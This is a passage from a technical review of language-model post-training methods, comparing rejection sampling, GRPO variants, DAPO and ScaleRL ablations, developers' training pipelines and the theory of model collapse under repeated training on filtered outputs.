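A software fault adds to the uncertainty. In Li's first supervised runs, the random seed did not change the order of the training data, so most repeated runs were exact copies. Li corrected this and repeated the main comparison at 1.5B. In the test of 20 losses, however, 12 versions had the same final loss in all five runs, and it is unclear why their reported accuracies differ between runs.

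### Limits of the "hierarchy of leverage"

Li ranks developers' choices by their effect on accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for sampling during training instead of using fixed data, and 1 for the loss function. The evidence for each figure is narrower than the ranking makes it seem.

Much of the 50 points comes from the starting models, since the untrained 7B model scored 45 points more than the untrained 1.5B model. The 9 points are SGRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5B, where it led SFT by only 3.6 points. At 3B and 7B, Li ran no method that samples during training, so the study cannot show whether SGRPO would have kept its lead when the other rankings reversed.

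The 1-point figure for the loss function leaves out the GRPO variants. SGRPO beat GSPO by 12.6 points at 0.5B and by about 18 at 1.5B, although the 1.5B GSPO score comes from a checkpoint after one pass through the data. Li calls this choice high-impact in the same paper. The range among the DPO losses is also far wider than 1 point if it includes the losses that did badly.

The ranking does not cover filtering, because Li's SFT runs used reference solutions rather than the model's own correct rollouts. RFT might have scored differently from SFT, since Setlur and colleagues found that solutions a model wrote itself made better training data than those from stronger models. The comparison of SFT with DPO also changes both the data source and the loss.

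### DAPO's step-by-step ablation

One ablation compares data selection with changes to the loss on the same benchmark. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 17,000 mathematics problems. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. The team then added five changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

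| Change, in the order added | AIME 2024 | Gain | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 | – | – |
| Ignore rollouts cut off by the length limit | 36 | 6 | Choice of rollouts |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.28 | 38 | 2 | Loss |
| Penalise very long rollouts | 41 | 3 | Reward |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 42 | 1 | Loss |
| Replace prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail | 50 | 8 | Choice of prompts |

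The two changes to the data added 14 of the 20 points, and the two changes to the loss added 3. Ignoring cut-off rollouts helps because a rollout can contain sound reasoning and still run out of space, and the usual penalty would then discourage that reasoning. The length penalty is gentler because it grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

Averaging over all tokens removes GRPO's division by the length of each rollout, so every token counts equally. The change added only 1 point, but *DAPO* reports that it also made training steadier.

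The largest gain, 8 points, came from dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose rollouts all have the same result. In GRPO, the rewards for such prompts already contribute nothing to the update, so the benefit must come mainly from the replacements. If 40% of prompts have uniform results, a batch of 512 contains only about 307 useful prompts, and dynamic sampling draws about 853 to get 512 useful ones. The model generates more rollouts for each update, but *DAPO* reports that training with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates.

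The size of these gains is uncertain, because 8 points on AIME 2024 correspond to only 2.4 problems and the paper reports no repeated runs. The gains also depend on the order in which the changes were added. Dynamic sampling came last, after the other four, and might have improved plain GRPO by more or less.

### Conflicting results for the same changes

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown puzzle and got no benefit from dynamic sampling. With it, accuracy stopped improving after about 75 steps and each step took over 25% longer. DAPO without dynamic sampling had the best scores on general tests, though it tied with GRPO on one.

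| Test | No training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses to a prompt, so that the model learns from mediocre ones. But the method in *DAPO* keeps or drops a whole prompt with all its rollouts, so either the explanation is wrong or Lian's software did something different. The model, the task and the batch also differed, so the result mainly shows that an 8-point gain on one set-up may not carry over to another.

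Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that the same technique can help one starting model and harm another. They tested individual techniques on base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Raising the upper clipping limit improved the instruction-tuned models but did little for the base models and sometimes harmed them. Averaging the loss over all tokens helped the base models, while the instruction-tuned models mostly did better with GRPO's original averaging method.

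These findings fit poorly with DAPO's ablation, in which Yu and colleagues used a base model and gained 2 points from the higher clipping limit. They also gained 6 points from ignoring cut-off rollouts at a limit of 20,480 tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues saw a clear benefit at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000.

Liu and colleagues also changed how GRPO scales its advantages. They still subtracted the group's mean reward, but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, GRPO gives the wrong one an advantage of −2.65. With a batch standard deviation of 0.5, it would be −1.75. Dividing every group by the same number also removes GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts, so the objective is again the plain pass rate. They report that a basic PPO loss without a value model outperformed both GRPO and DAPO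 when combined with this scaling and the average over all tokens.

### Ceiling and efficiency in ScaleRL

Comparisons at a single point in training can mislead, because one algorithm may learn faster while another ends up better. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated speed from final performance by fitting a curve to each run. Their study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and they chose most settings on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The curve describes the pass rate $R_C$ on 1,000 held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours:

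$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two of their runs differed in the length limit for rollouts. With about 14,000 tokens, the fitted values were $A = 0.610$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ and $B = 1.92$. With about 32,000 tokens, they were 0.645, 11,272 and 1.89. If both runs started at a pass rate of 0.30, a value chosen here for illustration, the curves would give these pass rates:

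| GPU-hours | Shorter rollouts | Longer rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The run with shorter rollouts is more efficient, but the run with longer rollouts has a higher performance ceiling and overtakes it at about 35,000 GPU-hours. A team that stopped both runs at 16,000 GPU-hours would see only the advantage of shorter rollouts.

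Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe close to GRPO, without a KL penalty and with DAPO's clipping. They first tested changes one at a time:

| Change | Effect when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Replace the DAPO loss with CISPO or GSPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Compute the model's last layer more precisely | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Leave out prompts with uniform results | Higher ceiling |
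| Stop reusing prompts with a pass rate of 0.9 or more | Higher ceiling |
| Change how advantages are normalised | Little difference |
| Send new weights to the samplers while they generate | Similar ceiling, reached much faster |

They then combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted seven of its choices, one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were now within the error margin of 0.02, estimated from three repeated runs. Going back to the DAPO loss lowered the efficiency exponent $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. Like the change of loss, the filter for prompts with uniform results raised the ceiling when tested alone but had no measurable effect on it within the full recipe.

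Other choices had larger effects on the ceiling. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and a larger model reached 0.710. The two batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step, so the gain did not come from more varied outputs. Low entropy coincided with stalled progress in Xiong and colleagues' RAFT++ runs, but this result suggests that entropy alone is a poor predictor of a run's performance.

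### Why a loss can matter alone and not in a full recipe

The choice of loss and the other parts of ScaleRL partly solve the same problem. The DAPO loss clips as PPO does, whereas CISPO only caps the weight on each token's gradient, so every token still contributes. For example, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 contributes no gradient under DAPO with an upper limit of 1.26, but contributes with a weight of 1.5 under CISPO with a cap of 4.

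A ratio can differ from 1 even when the model's weights haven't changed since sampling. Large training systems use different software to generate rollouts and to train, and rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities. Old samples add to the mismatch. More precise arithmetic and fresher samples keep the ratios closer to 1, so fewer tokens should cross DAPO's limit and the two losses should behave more alike. This would explain why the precision fix helped so much with losses like GRPO's and DAPO's but made little difference to the 8B model within ScaleRL.

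The separate tests may also have exaggerated the differences. Most lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some versions became unstable beyond that point, so their ceilings are extrapolated from short runs. The error margin of 0.02 comes from repeats of the stable ScaleRL recipe and may be too small for less stable versions.

CISPO still has a practical advantage over DAPO because it needs less tuning. Khatri and colleagues found that DAPO's performance ceiling depends on the upper clipping limit, while CISPO performed about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8. A team that cannot tune its loss may therefore see a large gap between the two that careful tuning would mostly close. Li's CISPO runs, however, failed with 73% to 85% of the ratios clipped and an undefined KL divergence. Given Khatri and colleagues' results, the cause is more likely a fault in Li's settings or software than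 a weakness of CISPO.

### When the algorithm decides whether training is stable

In long runs, the choice of algorithm can determine whether training continues. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable at about 3,500 GPU-hours. CISPO extended stable training to about 7,000, and the complete ScaleRL recipe ran for 100,000. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO broke down after 6,000. Li's whole study used about 235 GPU-hours, too few to reveal this kind of failure.

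The breakdowns often followed a rise in rollouts that hit the length limit. With batches of 768 rollouts, training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% were cut off, and performance did not recover without intervention. Under ScaleRL, the share cut off stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8B model. Longer tasks need not increase this share if the limit grows with them. When Khatri and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens, it briefly reached about 4% and then fell below 2%. They left multi-turn and agent tasks, where a model repeatedly acts and receives new information, to future work.

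Stale samples are a risk mainly when an algorithm makes many updates on them, as when PPO and GRPO collapsed in *HexIt* with 1,000 updates per batch. Training remained stable in ScaleRL, where the trainer can run only up to eight updates ahead of the samplers, which receive new weights even in the middle of a rollout. Khatri and colleagues write in their appendix that this way of sampling also raises the ceiling, but in their abstract that it mainly affects efficiency.

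GSPO and CISPO, two otherwise competitive losses, differed most clearly on Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. GSPO had almost matched CISPO on the 8B model, but several of its runs suddenly diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8B runs but not those on the much larger Scout. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug and found none. CISPO trained Scout without such failures. The more precise last layer, which had made little difference to the 8B model within ScaleRL, improved Scout's results. Scout was their only mixture-of-experts model and also their largest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

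## What developers report about their training pipelines

Most published training pipelines for large language models use both rejection sampling and policy optimisation, although the order and purpose of the stages have changed since 2023. Technical reports show what a team adopted and at what scale, and some of the models are hundreds of times larger than those in most controlled experiments. The reports are weaker evidence of what caused a gain, because a team usually changes the data, the reward models and often the starting model between versions, and rarely repeats a full training run with one stage missing. Teams also write mostly about the methods they kept, so readers learn little about how well a discarded method would have done with the same amount of tuning.

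### Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained five versions of its chat model, Llama 2-Chat, numbered V1 to V5. Until V4, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) after the initial supervised fine-tuning, keeping the answer that a reward model scored highest for each prompt. After V4, they also ran PPO, starting from the RFT checkpoint, for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, or roughly 18 to 37 hours in total.

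To illustrate the benefit of RFT, Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median reward among up to 100 answers per prompt. The highest reward rose with the number of answers while the median stayed flat, and they interpreted the gap as the potential gain from training on the best answer. But these are reward-model scores, which reward hacking can also raise. The team checked with a second reward model, trained on more varied public data, and saw no sign of reward hacking.

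V3, which was trained only on answers from V2, was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set and reported considerable improvements. This is useful practical advice, but without figures it doesn't show how large the effect was. The progress from V1 to V5 doesn't show how much RFT contributed either, because each version also came with new preference data, new prompts and better reward models.

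Meta used only the 70B model to generate answers for rejection sampling. It fine-tuned both the 70B model and the smaller versions on the selected answers, so the smaller versions learned from a larger model. Touvron and colleagues left analysis of the effect on the smaller models for future work.

Meta stopped using PPO with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with a new reward model, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. For the fine-tuning data, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best available model and used the reward model to select one. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The team considered complex reinforcement-learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

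This shows that RFT and DPO were practical for a model with 405 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about PPO, because Meta published no scores for the PPO runs and no details of how it tuned them. Meta also made the choice before verifiers became widely used in reinforcement learning and removed the need for a learned reward model in mathematics and code.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a sequence in which policy optimisation comes first and produces a better model to sample from. DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which ran GRPO directly on the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without any fine-tuning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read. R1 itself went through four stages:

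1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning.
2. It ran GRPO on mathematics, code, science and logic, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Once that training had converged, it sampled several answers per prompt from the resulting model and kept only correct ones. It also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 examples, to which it added about 200,000 on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. It then fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000.
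4. It ran a second reinforcement-learning stage, using verifiers for reasoning tasks and reward models for general ones.

A later version of the report, published in *Nature*, gives scores after each stage. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Benchmark | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
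|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Stage 3 restarted from the base model and used only imitation, yet the resulting model did at least as well on all four tests as the model that generated its reasoning examples. Training on filtered outputs can therefore transfer what a model has learned through reinforcement learning. The gains over stage 2 are harder to attribute because the 800,000 examples included new kinds of data. DeepSeek credits the improvement on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval to the general and software-engineering examples. A run on the same prompts without the correctness filter would have shown how much the filter mattered.

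Stage 4 added less than 2 points each on AIME and LiveCodeBench, but 25.5 on AlpacaEval. Policy optimisation was the main change from stage 1 to stage 2, when the AIME score rose by 15 points. By stage 4 the model had already had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning, so the small AIME gain there doesn't mean that policy optimisation does little for mathematics.

### Self-training and distillation

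Developers use rejection sampling for both self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of another version of the same model, and distillation, in which it learns from the outputs of a different, usually stronger model. Both can use the same loss function, but in distillation a larger model can supply solutions that the smaller one would almost never find itself.

When Meta trained Llama 3 to write code, the 8B and 70B models improved significantly after training on data from a larger model. In early experiments, the 405B model did not improve when trained on its own outputs, and sometimes got worse.

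Meta used software checks to add information from outside the model. The 405B model wrote a solution and unit tests, and software checked the code and ran the tests. When a check failed, the model received the error and tried again. The training set included only conversations that ended in a passing solution, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Meta produced about a million synthetic coding conversations this way. Meta's report doesn't give scores for the filter alone, so the benefit could come from removing bad code, from including examples of corrected mistakes, or from both.

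DeepSeek ran a more precise comparison using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. It fine-tuned one copy on R1's 800,000 examples to make one of its student models, and trained another copy with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own outputs | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
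| Fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Fine-tuning led by 25.6 points on AIME. DAPO's 50% on the same base model closed only a small part of that gap.

The comparison shows that a team with access to a much stronger model can often get more from training a small model on the stronger model's outputs than from running reinforcement learning on the small model. It does not show that RFT beats policy optimisation, because R1, which wrote the reasoning examples, has 671 billion parameters and had already gone through reinforcement learning. The student therefore benefited from both the size and the training of its teacher. A fair test of RFT would have trained the 32B model on its own correct answers. DeepSeek also found that reinforcement learning significantly improved the distilled models further, but it did not publish those results.

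Stage 3 of R1's own training is closer to self-training, because the model that wrote the reasoning examples and the one that learned from them were the same size and came from the same base model. Verifiers had guided the first model's training and then filtered its answers, so the examples still contained new information.

### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0

Tencent followed DeepSeek's pattern for a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token. According to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it a broad range of tasks, with a few tens of thousands of checked reasoning examples to establish the format. A first stage of GRPO then improved the reasoning, using 16 rollouts per prompt.

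Tencent used the resulting model to generate data instead of deploying it. The model wrote four answers to each question in a large pool, and Tencent applied three filters. The first kept answers that earned a high enough reward. The second used a language model to check the reasoning for coherence, repetition and use of the image. The third favoured questions whose retained answers agreed, to remove lucky guesses. About a million examples remained.

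The preference for agreement could increase the skew towards easy questions. Suppose the filter required all four answers to be correct. A question with a pass rate of 90% would pass the filter 66% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 50% only 6% of the time. If the filter required just one correct answer, the figures would be nearly 100% and 94%. Tencent's rule is less strict than requiring all four, and Tencent tried to balance the pool across types of task, but this does not ensure an even spread of difficulty.

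Tencent then fine-tuned the pretrained checkpoint on the million examples, together with ordinary question-and-answer data. It gives two reasons for going back to this checkpoint. The first is that rollouts from reinforcement learning mix sound and spurious reasoning, which is more an argument for filtering the rollouts than for restarting from the checkpoint. The second is that further training of the same model would preserve its narrow range of outputs. This is only partly convincing, because the new training data comes from that same model, though the much larger pool of questions and the direct answers probably restore some variety.

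The final stage ran GRPO on two copies of the retrained model. One copy learned tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing to an object or estimating a distance. The other learned tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, such as multiple-choice questions. Tencent found that short, precise answers suit the first kind of task, while longer reasoning often helps with the second, so it trained the copies separately and merged their parameters.

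The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for Tencent's previous small model and 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the strongest competitor of similar size. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of RFT. The new model also differs from its predecessor in its language model, vision encoder and fine-tuning data. Training a version that went straight from the first reinforcement-learning stage to the second would show whether the million filtered examples improved the model. Training another on those examples from the reinforcement-learned checkpoint would show whether the restart helped.

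### The 2026 open-weight pipelines

Three leading open-weight models released in 2026 finish their training with a different way of learning from other models. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026), from Moonshot AI, all describe extensive reinforcement learning. Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, a set of independent study notes on Moonshot AI's report, briefly outlines the order of K3's training stages.

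| Model | Reinforcement learning | Final transfer of skills |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | One model learns reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use | Checkpoints from earlier stages teach the last one |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Separate specialists learn different domains | More than ten specialists teach one model |
| Kimi K3 | Nine specialists learn different combinations of domain and reasoning effort | The specialists teach one model |

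Of the three pipelines, GLM-5's has the clearest role for rejection sampling. Z.ai used it to build the fine-tuning data for logical reasoning, and combined it with specialist models trained by reinforcement learning to improve the data for coding and agent tasks. Z.ai keeps some trajectories that contain errors, leaving the faulty parts in the text but excluding them from the loss, so the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

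For reinforcement learning on reasoning, Z.ai used a variant of GRPO and chose hard problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could. Requiring that another model can solve a problem helps exclude those with wrong answers or missing information. Z.ai also drew 32 rollouts per prompt, which suits hard problems. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 32 contains at least one success about 48% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of eight.

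The final stage in all three pipelines is on-policy distillation. The student writes its own rollout, and a teacher judges every token by the probability it would have given that token at the same point. In GLM-5, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is $\log 3 \approx +1.10$. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, it is about −1.39. There is no need for a verifier or for a group of rollouts to compare, so Z.ai samples only one rollout per prompt at this stage.

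On-policy distillation shares features with both RFT and GRPO. The samples are fresh and the update can lower the probability of a bad token, as in GRPO, but the knowledge comes from another model, as in the fine-tuning of R1's students. The teacher's probabilities grade each part of a rollout separately, so no filter discards whole rollouts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that fresh samples protect earlier skills, and Z.ai added an on-policy distillation stage to recover abilities that its model had lost while training on one objective after another.

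DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to replace a stage. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it had run reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains. For V4, it first trained each specialist with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then trained one student to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. DeepSeek states that this largely avoids the loss of performance common in mixed reinforcement learning, but its description of the change includes no scores for a version of V4 that kept the old stage. Z.ai had a better experience with mixing. It trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and tool use together and saw steady gains in all four. Those tasks all have answers that a program or judge model can mark as right or wrong, which may make them easier to combine than the wider range of domains that DeepSeek had to cover.

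Moonshot AI appears to have made a similar change, although the published summaries don't show why. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement-learning stage for the earlier model, while K3 learned from separate specialist models. Two companies adopted this structure within months of each other, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which suggests that the structure works at a very large scale. It is unclear how much on-policy distillation adds, because both companies also changed the model architecture and data.

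DeepSeek and Z.ai also compare the student with its teachers differently in on-policy distillation. Z.ai's formula uses only the token that the student generated. DeepSeek found that such estimates are noisy and often make training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every possible next token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Z.ai's estimate is then +0.59 or −1.61, depending on which token the student generates, while the full calculation gives a divergence of 0.51 every time. The full calculation takes more computation, with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens and more than ten teachers. Z.ai used a batch of 1,024 for this stage, which may have averaged out much of the noise.

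Some of the most specific evidence in these reports concerns software faults. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a form of attention in which a small component selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. Reinforcement learning broke down after a few steps, and entropy fell sharply, when the selection software could give different results on identical runs. A slower but repeatable version fixed the problem. Z.ai gives no figures, but because only this component changed, the cause is clearer than for most improvements in the final scores.

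*DeepSeek-V4* describes how interruptions can accidentally filter training data by length. DeepSeek's scheduler can stop a rollout at any moment to free processors for more urgent work. If the system then discarded the unfinished text and started again, short answers would be more likely to reach the training set. With a 10% chance of interruption for every 10,000 tokens, for example, a 10,000-token answer would finish 90% of the time and a 50,000-token answer only 59% of the time. If the model originally produced both equally often, about 60% of the answers in the training set would be short, regardless of quality. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as soon as the model generates it and resuming the rollout where it stopped.

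## Theory and experiments on repeated training on filtered outputs

Pipelines like those for Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 train a model on outputs selected from an earlier version. Over several generations, small losses of diversity can add up. Suppose a model solves a problem with strategy A 90% of the time and strategy B 10% of the time, and both are correct. A perfect correctness filter accepts both, so with unlimited samples the training set keeps the nine-to-one ratio. With eight samples, however, B is missing with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. A model that exactly fits a training set without B never uses B again, and no later filter can restore it.

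Even when B survives, its share fluctuates. One B among eight samples raises its share from 10% to 12.5%, and two raise it to 25%. B's average share over many repetitions stays at 10%, but the answers still become less varied. At first, two random answers use different strategies 18% of the time. Each round of $n$ samples multiplies this figure by $1 - 1/n$ on average, so ten rounds of eight samples reduce it to 4.7%, while ten rounds of 800 reduce it only to 17.8%. Real models usually lose strategies more slowly, because a few gradient steps don't set a probability to zero and a strategy missing from one problem's data may appear in another's.

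### Graded scores

Repeated selection by a graded score removes variety even with unlimited samples. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which a person picks one of $K$ outputs, favouring those with a higher reward $r$, and the next model trains on the picks. When $K$ is large, each round changes the model's distribution to

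$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_t}[e^{r(y)}]}$$

If strategy B scores 0.5 higher than A, B's odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ per round, and ten rounds raise its share from 10% to 94%. If A scores 0.5 higher, B's share drops from 10% to below 0.1% over the same ten rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeatedly training a model on its own filtered outputs converges to the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce, and that outputs with equal scores keep their original proportions relative to each other. A pass/fail filter gives every passing output the same score, so the proportions among passing outputs stay the same.

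They also tested the loop on an image generator, keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images in each round. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, although the reward was not designed to favour any class. A reward model for text could similarly favour some kinds of output without being designed to.

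A correctness filter can also favour one style of answer, if that style is more often right. Suppose a model writes half its answers as code, with 40% correct, and half as prose, with 20% correct. The accepted answers then contain two code answers for each prose answer. If each style's accuracy stayed the same, three rounds of filtering and retraining would make the ratio eight to one.

### Model collapse and the role of real data

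*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to what can happen without a filter. Each generation of models trained on the raw outputs of the previous one instead of the real data. The models drifted away from the original distribution and lost variety, which is known as model collapse.

A simple calculation shows why replacing the data matters. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of numbers, then produces a new batch of the same size scattered around its estimate. If the new batch replaces the old one, each generation adds as much error variance as the first, and after ten generations the total is ten times as large. If all batches stay in the pool, the newest makes up only $1/t$ of it in generation $t$ and adds $1/t^2$ as much variance. The total never exceeds

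$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the original.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same contrast in its experiments. Collapse stopped when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data, but not when it replaced the real data. Accumulation limits the error, but in the calculation the final variance is still up to 64% higher than that of an estimate from the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating too much synthetic data gave a worse final model than real data alone.

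*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left human filtering to future work, so its results don't directly cover RFT. But Llama 2 improved once Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to its training set, which suggests that accumulating data can help RFT too.

### How good the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, examined verification as another defence. They analysed a task with two possible labels, in which a generator mislabels a fraction $e$ of the examples. A verifier keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the correct labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a model trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if

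$$e < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

The threshold is the error rate before filtering at which correct and wrong labels are equally common among the kept examples. Above it, the model learns the opposite of the true labels. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises this threshold to 75%, compared with 50% without a filter.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its first-choice answers were correct to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. A search that kept 50 candidate answers found a correct one for 60.4%, but the candidate with the highest model probability was correct for only 19.2%, so the model could produce good answers without being able to identify them. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, while filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled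 the accuracy.

A model that writes better text does not always select better text. In a news summarisation test, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected among Llama-2's summaries about as well as random choice. The best filter compared each generated summary with a human-written one. It used human summaries for the whole training set, while the generator had trained on only an eighth of them, so part of the gain came from human information that the generator had not trained on. Both experiments covered only one round of retraining.

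Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of training on filtered outputs. In their theory, based on linear regression, the verifier has an imperfect estimate of the truth and accepts data close enough to that estimate. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate.

For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5 and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9.25, 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34. Its error falls from 2 to about 0.1 in two rounds, then rises towards 0.5, which a team that judged the method after two rounds would miss. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same end point.

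Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. Over 40 rounds, filtering improved its FID, a measure of distance from real images, to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 images. But the strongest verifier was also trained on those 60,000 images, and with weaker verifiers the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse. In a second test, a small language model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds. With a filter based on human summaries, its score rose and then levelled off. Without a filter, its score stayed near the starting level, so unfiltered retraining doesn't always cause a visible collapse within 15 rounds.

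An exact answer checker avoids most of this bias in judging correctness, but it cannot supply solutions the model never finds. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared filters on the same stream of problems, with the same number of retained examples. The test used competition problems that the starting model rarely or never solved. After RFT, the model solved 0 to 2 previously unsolved problems, whether the filter used the true answer or the model's own majority vote, compared with 8 to 11 after training with an external teacher.

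### How much variety language models lose

Results from language-model experiments differ on how much variety repeated training removes, partly because the experiments measure variety differently. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that outputs became less varied in both wording and meaning over successive rounds of SFT and DPO. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured pass@k on GSM8K and found no loss over repeated rounds when the filter used the true answers. When the verifier was a larger but imperfect model, pass@k fell because the trained model settled on wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

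These findings are compatible. A model that uses only one correct method per problem has lost variety but still has perfect pass@k. The lost methods matter when a harder problem needs one of them, which may explain why training on successes alone lowered pass@256 on MATH in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that reinforcement learning consistently reduces variety. In the trained models it examined, pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. But five or ten attempts are too few to test the claim of Yue and colleagues, who found that base models outperformed trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

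### The Echo Chamber experiments

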